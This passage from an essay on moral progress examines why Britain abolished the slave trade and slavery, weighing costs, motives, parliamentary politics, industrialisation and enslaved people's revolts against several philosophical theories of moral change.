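The philosopher Nigel Pleasants doubts that ignorance of slavery's wrongness was the main obstacle to abolition. For most of history, people accepted slavery as natural and unavoidable. Pleasants argues that they went along with it because they could not see how to do without it, and that moral criticism cannot succeed without a feasible alternative. In the inequality, an alternative such as wage labour lowers C. But moral objections could also help produce alternatives, since people who already object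 to a practice have more reason to look for a substitute.

Cohen (1997) argues in *The arc of the moral universe* that slavery's injustice helped to bring it down. Slavery was unjust partly because it denied people things that matter a great deal to anyone, such as dignity and control over their own lives. For the same reason, enslaved people resisted, ran away and worked no harder than they had to, and their owners had to keep paying for force. This made slavery harder to sustain than a system that gave workers more of what they needed. Cohen adds that some people opposed slavery because they recognised that it was unjust.

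The resistance in Cohen's account is a form of leverage, so injustice would not weaken a practice in the same way if the victims could not resist. Slavery also survived resistance for thousands of years, so the damage resistance did to it cannot have been overwhelming.

### What each view predicts

These writers were mostly explaining the past, so several of the predictions below are inferences from their theories.

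| View | When protection should come | What cost people will bear | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer: impartial reasoning | After the arguments spread, even if the group is useless and harmless to others | Possibly a large one | People come to reject the arguments |
| Appiah: honour | Soon after people whose respect matters begin to despise the practice | As much as their reputation is worth to them | Those people stop caring, or start to admire the practice |
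| Buchanan and Powell: security | When a society is safe and has a surplus | What a comfortable society can spare | War, scarcity or a false alarm |
| Sauer: institutions | As improvements build up in institutions | A modest one, since institutions reduce the need for sacrifice | Someone dismantles the institutions |
| Anderson: contestation | After the group, or perhaps its advocates, disrupts business as usual | A large one, if the powerful can no longer dictate terms | The group loses its means of protest |
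| Pleasants: feasible alternatives | After people can see how to do without the practice | A small one | The alternative fails |
| Cohen: injustice as a burden | As resistance makes the practice harder to sustain | A small one by the end | Force becomes cheaper |

Some cases could help decide between these views. If people knowingly accepted large losses to protect a group that could not resist, when no cheap alternative was in sight, that would support Singer and count against Pleasants. If a country withdrew protection during a crisis although its moral arguments and institutions had not changed, that would support Buchanan and Powell. Many cases will be less clear. The philosopher Federico Bina notes that social movements, changes in public opinion, moral reflection and economic change combined to produce the best-known examples of moral progress. In such cases, it may be most useful to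 examine what was missing when earlier attempts failed.

Moral commitment cannot change a law unless someone with power acts on it, and views differ on how that happens. Suppose a law would bring a group a benefit worth 100 at a cost of 15. Most people have a concern of 0.5 for the group, but together they hold only 10% of the power. The few who hold the other 90% have a concern of 0.05. The average concern weighted by power, m, is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. Although most people care a good deal, the law fails because the benefit multiplied by m is 9.5, which is less than the cost of 15.

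Three changes could each get the law passed. Argument or shame might raise the concern of the powerful few to 0.12, which would bring the total to 15.8. The sympathetic majority might increase its share of power to 25%, which would bring the total to 16.25. Or someone might find an alternative that cuts the cost to 9.

Singer and Appiah give reasons to think that moral commitment can grow without a shift in power or a reduction in what the powerful must give up. If it can, a group without leverage has some hope even when its advocates are weak and protecting it requires a large sacrifice. If every real success has also needed one of those other changes, the group's prospects depend mainly on who its advocates are and how much the powerful would have to give up.

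## Whether Britain ended slavery against its own interests

The enslaved people of the British Caribbean had no vote in Britain and, short of revolt, no way to pressure its government. British merchants and planters made a great deal of money from them. If Britons knowingly gave up something valuable and got little back, abolition shows that people with power can sometimes make a large sacrifice for a group that cannot reward them. If slavery had already stopped being profitable, or if abolition served some other British interest, the case supports the leverage view.

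The national campaign began in 1787, when abolitionists founded a London committee to coordinate local groups. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the enslaved people in the colonies after a period of forced "apprenticeship", and in 1838 it ended the apprenticeships early. Meanwhile the Royal Navy hunted slave ships sailing under other flags, and British diplomats bribed and threatened other governments to end the trade. These efforts continued until 1867, when Cuba, the last large importer, banned the trade.

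### Was slavery still worth having?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that slavery had helped pay for British industrialisation and then outlived its usefulness. The sugar colonies relied on a protected market in Britain. As they declined and manufacturers came to want free trade, Britain had less and less reason to defend the planters. Williams accepted that the abolitionists had led an important mass movement, but thought it succeeded because economic change had already weakened its opponents.

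In *Econocide* (1977), whose title likens abolition to economic suicide, Seymour Drescher replied that Britain's slave economy was thriving when Parliament acted against it. The figures for the years before 1807 support his argument. According to Kaufmann and Pape, British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07.

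Kaufmann and Pape treat Williams's claim of decline as discredited, but some historians still defend parts of it. In *Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries* (2026), to which Walvin also contributed, Katie Donington points out that older colonies such as Jamaica suffered from exhausted soil, while British Guiana stayed highly profitable until abolition. Nicholas Radburn adds that trade with India was overtaking Caribbean slavery, so ending slavery did not endanger the empire. Even if Caribbean slavery was still growing, it could matter less to Britain as other trade grew faster.

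Williams's argument fits the abolition of slavery in 1833 better than the ban on the slave trade in 1807. In the thirty-five years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1833 the planters had much less to defend. But Parliament had helped cause their decline by cutting off their supply of new labour. If Parliament passed the ban for moral reasons, the planters' weakness in 1833 was partly the result of a moral decision, so it is poor evidence that economics drove the whole process.

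### What it cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of theirs between 1975 and 1996 in foreign aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donor's own goods.

| Source of loss | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppressing the trade | 0.05% |
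| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself and the goods sold to slavers | 0.55% |
| Fewer British goods sold in West Africa | 0.17% |
| Fewer British goods sold in the West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The items actually add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that item out of the total to avoid double-counting some of the goods supplied to slave traders.

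Very little of this was public spending. The historian Alan Lester criticises campaigners for a memorial to the navy's anti-slavery squadron for quoting the whole sum as the squadron's cost. Only the first item, 0.05%, paid for suppression, and that includes diplomats and courts as well as ships. Most of the rest is money that Britons would supposedly have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and supply slave colonies.

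Those forgone earnings are hard to estimate. If a manufacturer sold £100 of goods a year to slave traders and, after 1807, found other customers for £80 of them, Britain lost £20 of sales a year rather than £100. Kaufmann and Pape do not show the calculation behind each item, so it is unclear how far they allowed for this. They also assume that the slave colonies would otherwise have kept prospering for sixty years.

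The figure for sugar prices is debatable for a different reason. Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, which cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. But Britain had favoured colonial sugar long before it turned against slavery, so abolition cannot explain the whole cost. Some of the money also went to planters, many of whom lived in England. Likewise, taxpayers paid for the compensation, but other Britons often received it.

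The sacrifice would be large even on a much lower estimate. If Britain made up two-thirds of the lost trade, exports and shipping elsewhere, and the other items are right, the cost would still be about 0.9% of national income a year, roughly four times the later figure for foreign aid.

Kaufmann and Pape also report that Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, since Cuba and Brazil had more fresh land. About 5,000 Britons, including soldiers and officials in West Africa as well as sailors, died in the effort to suppress the slave trade, mostly from disease. In a webinar for History Reclaimed, a group that defends Britain's imperial record, the naval historian Andrew Lambert counts more than 2,000 casualties on the warships.

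Britons had plenty of warning that ending slavery would be expensive. Defenders of slavery energetically publicised the likely losses, and people with no stake in the matter usually made pessimistic estimates too. Britain persisted even after the abolitionists' more hopeful forecasts proved wrong, when other countries did not follow its example and sugar grown by free workers was more expensive.

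### Whether anyone in Britain gained

Kaufmann and Pape conclude that almost nobody gained materially except the enslaved and the farmers in India and Egypt who competed with the West Indies. The navy acquired bases in West Africa, but they were thousands of miles from the important sea routes and were of little use except against slavers.

Other historians think the state gained more from abolition. Robin Blackburn notes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that the naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion. British politicians also expected the United States to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to get all the moral credit. Radburn argues that abolition later gave Britain a pretext to police the seas and to attack and annex the lands of African rulers who refused to sign anti-slavery treaties.

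Safety and prestige may well have made abolition easier for politicians to accept in 1807. The African conquests are a weaker explanation. Kaufmann and Pape date Britain's first commercially promising acquisition in Africa, Lagos, to 1861, and members of Parliament could hardly have foreseen it in 1807.

### The abolitionists' motives

By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery immoral, according to Kaufmann and Pape, but hardly anyone organised against it before the 1780s. They trace the change to the Protestant Dissenters, who were more concerned about the state of England than about foreigners.

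The law barred Dissenters from the universities and many public offices, and made them marry in Anglican chapels and pay tithes to the Church of England. That church owned two slave plantations on Barbados, and colonial governments persecuted Dissenting missionaries who preached to the enslaved. Many Dissenters therefore saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church as a single corrupt power. They also believed that sins were connected, so slavery abroad would gradually corrupt institutions at home and bring God's punishment on the country. Money mattered little to them compared with these dangers. John Wesley, the leader of the Methodists, wrote in 1774 that if the tropics could not be farmed without slaves, it would be better to leave the islands uncultivated.

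Abolitionists knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. They hoped to turn freed people into pious Christians and docile, productive workers. The treatment of captives whom the navy took off slave ships fits this attitude. According to Lester, the law of 1807 let officials enlist these captives or bind them to unpaid work for up to fourteen years. The authorities forced at least 8,000 into military service and later shipped thousands of others to the Caribbean to replace enslaved workers. Abolitionists did not make all these decisions, but officials who cared chiefly about the captives would have asked them where they wanted to go.

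The Dissenters may have been pursuing an interest of their own, since weakening the planters also weakened their opponents in their quarrel with the establishment. Kaufmann and Pape reply that most of the Dissenters' causes promised them little or no money, and that the one with large economic stakes, free trade, conflicted with anti-slavery.

In 1841 the government, led by the Whigs, the party more open to reform, proposed ending the extra duty on foreign sugar. Sugar would have become cheaper, but British shoppers would have been buying it from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. Most abolitionists cared more about opposing slavery than about cheaper sugar, and they opposed the plan. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took their side, thirty-three Whig members deserted their party, and the government fell.

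Britons gave up a great deal to end slavery, but they refused some sacrifices that touched their daily lives. In 1846, Parliament equalised the sugar duties after all. Sugar production boomed in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the fight over the duties was the only time that opponents of the abolitionists' demands mobilised on a large scale. Britain also kept buying cotton grown by enslaved Americans, which, as Radburn notes, helped to power its Industrial Revolution.

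### How a minority won in Parliament

In the years before 1807, about thirty members of the House of Commons opposed slavery out of religious conviction. The planters and their allies had a similar number of firm supporters, so neither side could win without the votes of politicians who cared more about other issues.

The abolitionists' main resource was public support. In 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, nearly a fifth of the adult male population. More people signed the petitions than had voted for the Parliament that received them. But the House of Lords blocked abolition, and the French Revolution then made conservatives afraid of any reform. The Commons narrowly defeated abolition bills six times between 1795 and 1805.

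By 1806 fear of revolution had receded, but years of wartime repression had left the government needing public approval. The Tories, the dominant conservative party, wanted to look responsive without giving more people the vote. The Whigs wanted wider reform but could not get it. Abolishing the slave trade suited both parties because the losses would fall mainly overseas and Britain's political order would stay intact. After the Tory leader William Pitt died in January 1806, a coalition dominated by Whigs took office and banned the trade within about a year.

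Kaufmann and Pape call the abolitionists' alliance with politicians a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on issues that each cares about. The abolitionists, or "Saints", had little to trade because they would not compromise on slavery and disagreed among themselves on other subjects. They could offer politicians only the credit of joining a popular moral cause. Politicians who sought that credit were serving their own interests, but it was valuable only because so many ordinary people cared about the enslaved or feared the consequences of slavery.

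After the Reform Act of 1832, the Dissenters could vote as well as petition. Anti-slavery societies asked candidates to promise to support emancipation, and between 140 and 200 who promised won seats. In 1833 the societies delivered 5,020 petitions with almost 1.5 million signatures, nearly twice the number of voters in the country. The new government was still slow to act until Thomas Fowell Buxton, the abolitionist leader in the Commons, threatened to introduce a motion himself.

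### The rise of the manufacturers

Meanwhile, the Industrial Revolution was enriching manufacturers, who had few ties to slavery. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, argue that this gave power to people already inclined to oppose slavery. They collected about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and studied which of 9,134 parishes the petitions came from.

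Industrial and farming parishes differed in many ways, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence that industrialisation increased petitioning. Figueroa and Fouka used two conditions that existed long before the campaign. Parishes with coal underground were more likely to industrialise as coal consumption grew across England, and parishes that had a water mill in the fifteenth century tended to industrialise early. They tested whether these parishes increased their petitioning faster as the national economy industrialised. Because they followed each parish over time, fixed differences between parishes cannot explain the result.

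People might also have built mills in places that were unusual for some other reason, so Figueroa and Fouka used water flow and the slope of the land to predict where a mill would have worked best. All these approaches linked industry to more petitions. Something else that spread in the same places at the same time, such as Methodism, could still explain part of the link, so the evidence on individuals is important.

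One petition from Manchester in 1806 survives with its signatures. Manufacturers were the largest group among the signatories whose occupations Figueroa and Fouka could identify, and they signed earlier than merchants and attorneys, which suggests that they were more central to the campaign. Among prominent men of the period, manufacturers were more likely than other social groups to join the anti-slavery society, and they gave it more money. Only being a Quaker predicted membership more strongly.

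In 1833, members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely to vote for low compensation to slave owners and better conditions for the apprentices, and neither party nor religion explained the difference. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to slave ownership, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests, 15% of those from the gentry and 7% of those with noble titles.

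Figueroa and Fouka counted moral words in speeches from 1832–33 to study values. They call language about harm and fairness universalist, and language about loyalty and authority communal. Industrialists used more universalist language, even when discussing subjects other than slavery, which makes it less likely that they adopted moral language merely to win the argument over slavery. Aristocrats used less universalist language. They also voted for abolition less than their few links to slavery would suggest, although that difference was not statistically significant.

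Figueroa and Fouka also looked for selfish motives. They found that members' views on free trade did little to explain their votes, which counts against Williams's view that industrialists wanted to break the planters' monopoly. Textile manufacturers voted much like other industrialists.

The findings resemble the worked example in which a group with more concern gains a larger share of power, so the average concern rises even though nobody has changed their mind. They are weaker evidence of sacrifice, because most industrialists owned no slaves and could oppose slavery without losing property. The Sheffield cutlers are better evidence that manufacturers would accept losses for their beliefs, because they expected to lose exports.

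Figueroa and Fouka found that popular support for abolition in a constituency did not influence how its member voted, which is hard to square with Kaufmann and Pape's emphasis on electoral pressure from Dissenters. Both accounts could still be right, because only about one man in seven could vote and a town's petitions may not have reflected the views of its electors. Figueroa and Fouka also found that anti-slavery votes responded to labour unrest. This supports the view that politicians used a popular cause to distract from grievances at home. If so, enslaved people in the Caribbean benefited from British workers' much greater capacity to cause unrest.

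### Paying the owners

In 1833, Parliament voted to pay slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual revenue. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5% of Britain's annual output and defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to free more than 800,000 people.

Most abolitionists opposed the payment to slave owners because they denied that anyone could rightfully own a person. Working-class radicals objected to their taxes going to wealthy planters. Kaufmann and Pape explain that the payment passed largely because the upper classes still dominated Parliament, including the Whig majority, and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without compensation. By then the planters had only twelve to nineteen firm supporters in the Commons, too few to block emancipation alone, but abolitionists needed the consent of property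 owners in general, including many who owned no slaves.

Compensation changed who bore the cost of emancipation without reducing the total cost to the country. A planter who stands to lose £1,000 will fight hard to prevent it. If 10,000 taxpayers lose two shillings each instead, the total is the same, but few of them will organise against the law. So whether a reform passes can depend less on its total cost than on whether that cost falls on people who are able to stop it.

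The enslaved received no compensation and had to go on working for their former owners as apprentices. Parliament did not need their consent. The £20 million paid to the owners did help the apprentices indirectly a few years later, when abolitionists argued that the country had paid to end slavery but it was continuing under another name. In March 1838, 215 of the 484 members voting in the Commons supported an immediate end to apprenticeship, although the leaders of both parties opposed it. The government gave way after another round of petitions.

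Slaveholders in the United States had far more wealth and political power, and Kaufmann and Pape argue that only war could defeat them.

### Keeping the patrols going

After Britain freed its own slaves, it also tried to stop other countries' slave trading, though it could have left that decision to them. It increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty by the mid-1840s. Critics in Parliament wanted to bring the ships home, but in 1850 the Commons defeated a motion to do so.

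In *The Long Campaign* (2025), Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on ending Britain's patrols against the slave trade. According to Marginal Revolution, they found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols, and that Britain gained no direct economic benefit from them. At their height, the patrols used more than 14% of the navy's fleet. Britain kept ships off West Africa even during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, but the historian David Eltis, quoted by Lester, shows that the squadron shrank when the navy needed ships elsewhere.

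Kaufmann and Pape give more weight to electoral politics. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4% to 16% of the vote, which was less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate, so neither party could safely offend them. By the 1840s officials were also used to the policy, and some politicians thought Britain would look foolish if it gave up. Gwee and Tan's finding suggests that conviction mattered in Parliament too, which is compatible with the electoral explanation. But the patrols accounted for only part of the smallest item in Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, so they are better evidence of persistence than of willingness to make a great sacrifice.

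The naval patrols achieved less than their supporters hoped. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and took about 150,000 people off them, while traders carried about 2.1 million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. Pressure on the importing countries worked better. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil began to enforce its own ban.

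### Whether abolition had to happen

Christopher Leslie Brown asks in *Moral Capital* (2006) why the British campaign began when it did, given that people had disapproved of slavery for decades without acting. He emphasises the American Revolution, during which Britons mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and Americans replied that Britain ran the slave trade. Slavery became a test of each side's virtue. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore the nation's reputation. It also gave campaigners moral standing they could use for other purposes, such as the religious revival that many evangelicals wanted. Brown concludes that the movement might easily never have arisen.

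Kaufmann and Pape's evidence fits this account. They note that many Britons saw the loss of the American colonies as a sign of God's anger, which helps explain why the campaign took off in the 1780s. Independence also removed the slaveholders of Virginia and the Carolinas from the empire, which left the abolitionists with a smaller and weaker opposition.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that economic change did not make abolition inevitable and that the modern world could have industrialised while keeping slavery. Slavery had existed in many societies, but organised campaigns to abolish it were extremely rare. If MacAskill is right, even the best-known example of moral progress depended on a good deal of luck.

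This goes further than Brown's argument about one movement in one country. Without the British campaign of the 1780s, another might have begun later or somewhere else. Several historians describe causes broad enough to make that plausible, although they were not replying to MacAskill. James Walvin treats abolition as part of a wider turn against cruelty that also affected the penal code and the treatment of children and animals, and he links it to rising literacy and the spread of print. Gelien Matthews stresses the repeated revolts of the enslaved, which would have kept frightening governments even if Britons had not campaigned. Figueroa and Fouka's findings also suggest that industrialisation would have strengthened any later movement, though they cannot show that one would have started without the early activists.

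Donington thinks abolition required several causes to occur together. A small change in any of them could have prevented abolition if every one was essential, but might only have delayed it if some could substitute for others.

Evidence from other countries is mixed on whether abolition depended on the British movement. Denmark abolished its slave trade in 1802, before Britain, and Haiti abolished slavery itself after a successful revolution, so the British movement was not the only route to abolition. But France abolished slavery in the 1790s, restored it in 1802 and did not end it for good until 1848. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 yet did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slavers from using its flag. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. Brazil and Cuba enforced their bans only under British coercion, so without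 the British campaign the trade to both countries could have lasted well beyond 1867.

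## What enslaved people's own resistance contributed

British abolition is strong evidence of moral commitment only if enslaved people could do little to force it. But enslaved people revolted, and in Haiti they won. If fear of revolt pushed Parliament to act, they had some leverage, and abolition is weaker evidence of what people will do for a group that has none.

### Haiti and Jamaica

The Haitian Revolution began in August 1791 in the French sugar colony of Saint-Domingue. According to Public Books' *How Haiti Destroyed Slavery and Led the Way to Freedom* (2024), the rebels had destroyed more than 1,500 plantations by the middle of September, and between 40,000 and 80,000 people were in revolt by the end of the year. In 1793 they won formal freedom for everyone enslaved in the colony. Napoleon later sent an army, eventually more than 60,000 strong, to restore slavery. The rebels defeated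 it and declared independence on 1 January 1804. Their revolt gave them leverage because it made slavery impossible for France to keep in the colony.

It is harder to tell how much Haiti did for enslaved people elsewhere. Public Books credits it with opening the way to abolition throughout the Atlantic world and calls it a huge factor in Britain's ban on the slave trade. The clearest example is from 1816, when Haiti's president, Alexandre Pétion, gave Simón Bolívar money, weapons and soldiers for his war against Spain in South America, on condition that he abolish slavery. But Haiti's example could also help defenders of the slave trade in Britain. *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* (Høgsbjerg 2023) quotes an 1807 petition in which West Indian planters and merchants cited the new black state near Jamaica as a reason not to reopen the question of the slave trade.

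Three large revolts followed in Britain's own colonies. Some 4,000 people rose in Barbados in 1816 and at least 9,000 in Demerara, now part of Guyana, in 1823. The largest, the Baptist War, began in Jamaica on 27 December 1831, when a fire on a hilltop estate gave the signal. Its leader, Samuel Sharpe, belonged to a Baptist church. *Revolutionary Jamaica* (Age of Revolutions, 2017) reports more than £1 million in damage and fourteen planters killed. According to *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022), militia and regular troops took several weeks to end the revolt and reportedly killed about 500 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people.

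In all three colonies, rumours had spread that Britain had already granted freedom or new rights and that the planters were withholding them. Some of the rebels' aims resembled those of strikers. One Demerara leader proposed that everyone stop work and ask for another free day each week, but the others rejected the plan. In Jamaica the main demand seems to have been payment for work.

The authorities crushed all of these revolts. Enslaved people could not expel the British as the Haitians had expelled the French, so any leverage they had must have come from making slavery more expensive or more frightening to maintain.

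### How a defeated revolt might win votes

*Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan 2024) argues that revolts changed what slave owners wanted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Jamaican field hand is worth £40 to an owner in Bristol, who refuses when the government offers him £25 to free her. Then a revolt burns the estate's buildings, the colony raises taxes to pay for soldiers, and he starts to worry about the next revolt. If the field hand is now worth only £20 to him, he would probably accept the £25.

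Owners also found it hard to sell. The government restricted sales of slaves between colonies from 1819 and almost banned them in 1825, and few people in Britain wanted to buy Caribbean property. Compensation would turn a risky and distant asset into cash. In the inequality, the damage owners fear from future revolts belongs under P, while damage already done reduces C, because owners have less left to give up.

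Leon-Ablan tested this on 192 English and Welsh boroughs in the Parliament that met in January 1833. The abolition bill passed its second reading unopposed, so there is no list of who supported it. Instead, he used seven votes on compensation and apprenticeship from that June and July. The abolitionists lost all seven, and the names of the losing side survive. He counted a borough as supporting abolition if any of its MPs voted with the abolitionists at least once. He then counted the residents of each borough who owned slaves in colonies where at least 1,000 people had revolted between 1823 and 1832.

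A borough with 2.7 times as many of these owners as another was about 14 percentage points more likely to side with the abolitionists. Leon-Ablan multiplied this effect by the average borough's exposure to revolts and by the number of boroughs, and concluded that revolts accounted for about 43 votes, or 37 if he used the median borough. Only 89 boroughs supported the abolitionists, so he is crediting revolts with at least two-fifths of them. However, the reported standard error is large enough to be compatible with anything from about 5 votes to about 80.

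The obvious worry is that people who owned slaves in Jamaica happened to live in towns that already opposed slavery. Leon-Ablan offers several replies:

- **Pledges.** Before the election, abolitionists published the names of candidates who had promised to support them. Boroughs more exposed to revolts were no more likely to have such a candidate or to elect one.
- **Differences within Jamaica.** The Baptist War affected only four parishes in the north-west. Boroughs with more owners in those parishes were more likely to support abolition, even when he compared them only with other boroughs that had ties to Jamaica.
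- **Differences between colonies.** Ties to Jamaica and Guyana, which had large revolts, predicted support for abolition. Ties to Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent did not do so reliably.
- **Rugged land.** Hills make it easier to organise a revolt and escape afterwards. Leon-Ablan therefore used the ruggedness of the colonies where a borough's residents owned slaves to predict its exposure to revolts, and found almost the same effect on votes.

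The last test is valid only if rugged land affected votes solely by making revolts more likely. But hills also make it harder to grow sugar and carry it to port, which could have made owners more willing to sell. Leon-Ablan adjusted for recent changes in each colony's sugar exports, but not for how profitable its plantations were to begin with. The Demerara revolt also took place on flat coastal land, with no hills to help the rebels.

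The comparison between colonies is also weak. The estimated effect for St Vincent, which had no large revolt, is slightly larger than the effect for Jamaica, though less precise. Leon-Ablan treats Antigua as a colony without a large revolt, although his appendix lists unrest there in 1831 among revolts that involved thousands. The total number of slave owners in a borough predicts support for abolition nearly as well as the number who owned slaves in colonies with revolts. He did not adjust for population, and large towns probably had more slave owners and more radicals.

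### Whether the owners changed their minds

Leon-Ablan collected the prices of enslaved people from the records of Jamaica's assembly to show that revolts lowered their market value. Prices fell suddenly after the Argyle War, a smaller revolt in the winter of 1823–24, and kept falling. Exports also dropped. Spending on security rose sharply during the Baptist War.

The price series ends in 1827, four years before the Baptist War, and comes from the forced sales of bankrupt estates. Abolitionists had also relaunched their campaign in 1823, which could have frightened buyers. Leon-Ablan answers that abolition was still unlikely then and would have affected every colony. But he has prices only for Jamaica, so he cannot show whether slaves kept their value in colonies that had no revolt.

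A few owners did change sides. The Marquis of Chandos, chairman of the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves. Leon-Ablan also found that 64 of the 110 members who voted with the abolitionists had made no public promise to do so. He suggests that owners elected ordinary candidates and then pressed them in private for abolition on favorable terms.

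The seven votes are strong evidence against this explanation. In three, the abolitionist side opposed the £20 million for the owners or tried to reduce it. In a fourth, it wanted to hold back half the money until apprenticeship ended. In the other three, it tried to secure wages for the freed people or limit their unpaid labour. An owner who hoped to be bought out at a good price would have wanted his MP to vote the other way every time. Figueroa and Fouka treated such votes as signs of hostility to slave owners, which seems the more natural reading.

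Leon-Ablan's text is also marked as work in progress, so he may yet deal with some of these problems. The current draft shows a link between revolts and votes, but it does not establish that revolts persuaded owners to sell.

### Centuries of revolt without abolition

The Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques thinks many scholars have exaggerated what revolts achieved. His essay opens Drescher and Emmer's *Who Abolished Slavery?* (2010) and is followed by ten commentaries by other historians.

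Marques points out in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery* that enslaved people resisted in antiquity and the Middle Ages, but no abolition followed. Spartacus's army fought Rome for two years in the 70s BC, and in the ninth century the Zanj, enslaved East Africans and their allies, held much of southern Iraq for over a decade. If revolts went on for two thousand years without ending slavery, something else must have changed in the late eighteenth century.

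Marques is answering historians such as Nelly Schmidt, who wrote that a slave rebellion preceded and hastened every decree of emancipation in the European colonies she studied. He replies that this ignores most Western countries, and that in most cases the revolts came decades or centuries before emancipation. He also objects to treating every escape, suicide and poisoning as part of a struggle against slavery as an institution. Someone who runs away wants to be free, but may have no plan to free anyone else. Some of the conspiracies historians count may never have existed, because the authorities usually got the confessions by torture.

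Marques's argument works well against the claim that revolts were enough to end slavery, but it doesn't show that revolts contributed nothing once Britain had an antislavery campaign. A revolt that would have led only to executions in 1700 might have led to a parliamentary inquiry in 1832, because by then many voters and petitioners sympathised with the rebels.

### Revolt and campaign together

Matthews (2002), in *Slave Rebellions in the Discourse of British Anti-Slavery*, traces how British abolitionists came to use the revolts. At first the revolts embarrassed them. Planters accused them of stirring up rebellion, and after the Barbados revolt of 1816 the abolitionists lay low for a time. Later they began to use the revolts against the planters. They pointed out that the Demerara rebels had destroyed no plantation property and that rebels in general seldom tried to kill their masters,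 and they publicised the colonists' brutal revenge. They also defended John Smith, a missionary whom a court-martial in Demerara sentenced to death.

The Jamaican revolt gave abolitionists a more urgent argument. The Anti-Slavery Society had already turned towards rapid emancipation in May 1830, so the revolt did not create that demand. But in April 1831 its parliamentary leader, Buxton, was still asking only for the freedom of enslaved infants. In May 1832, a few months after the revolt, he made the movement's first motion in Parliament to free all enslaved people. One of his four reasons was the danger of rebellion, and he told members that they would soon have to choose between granting freedom and facing a war. The Reform Act was not yet law, so its new voters cannot explain this change.

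Ministers took the danger seriously. The Commons set up a committee in 1832, and one of its central questions was whether granting freedom was riskier than refusing it. Lord Howick, a minister at the Colonial Office, had warned that delay would lead to disaster. When the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, presented the government's plan in May 1833, he justified it by the risk of a slave war as well as the immorality of slavery and the defiance of the colonists.

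Buxton expressed the same fear of revolt in private as he did in Parliament, as the leverage view predicts. He prayed that freedom would come without bloodshed, and told his sister that he would rather give up the £20 million than see fighting in the colonies. When the abolitionist Joseph Sturge complained that a firmer stand would have denied the planters any compensation, Buxton replied that slavery would then have been "extinguished by a rebellion".

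This fear had limited influence. Buxton warned that apprentices would revolt if they had to work without wages, since the refusal to work unpaid had been the main cause of the Jamaican revolt. In July 1833 the Commons voted 158 to 151 against his attempt to limit apprenticeship. Parliament shortened the term from the twelve years first proposed but kept the unpaid labour. Matthews studied what abolitionists said about revolts rather than what caused emancipation, so her evidence cannot show how many members the argument persuaded.

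She does show why the revolts and the campaign were stronger together. Enslaved people revolted partly because they had heard that people in Britain were on their side, and the campaigners used the revolts to argue that slavery could not last. The inequality leaves out this effect because it adds pressure to concern, but a revolt puts more pressure on a government that is reluctant to shoot the rebels, and that reluctance depends on concern for them.

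Enslaved people also put pressure on Parliament without violence. In *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, the historian Max Mishler describes how they used the limited legal protections Britain introduced after 1807. They complained to magistrates about beatings, hunger and the separation of families, and by the 1820s they were petitioning in groups. The case files went to London, where officials cited them to criticise colonial slave law and abolitionists used them to demand immediate freedom. Advocates could not easily have gathered this evidence themselves.

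### The American Civil War

In the United States, enslaved people had worse prospects of a successful revolt. Clegg writes in *Roads to Freedom* that Robin Blackburn stresses that they faced a larger, well-armed white population, backed by local vigilantes and the state. Their opportunity came when white Americans turned on one another. After the United States took vast territories from Mexico in 1848, northerners who hoped to settle there feared that planters would bring in slaves to work the mines. These homesteaders and the abolitionists, each a minority, joined forces. The homesteaders had their own interest in stopping the spread of slavery, whatever they thought of the people enslaved.

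Once the American Civil War began in 1861, enslaved people could take their labour to the other side, which Jamaican field hands could not do. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the historian W. E. B. Du Bois called their flight to the Union army a "general strike". He estimated that it directly involved perhaps half a million of the nearly four million enslaved people. The Confederacy lost workers who grew its food and dug its fortifications, and the Union gained them.

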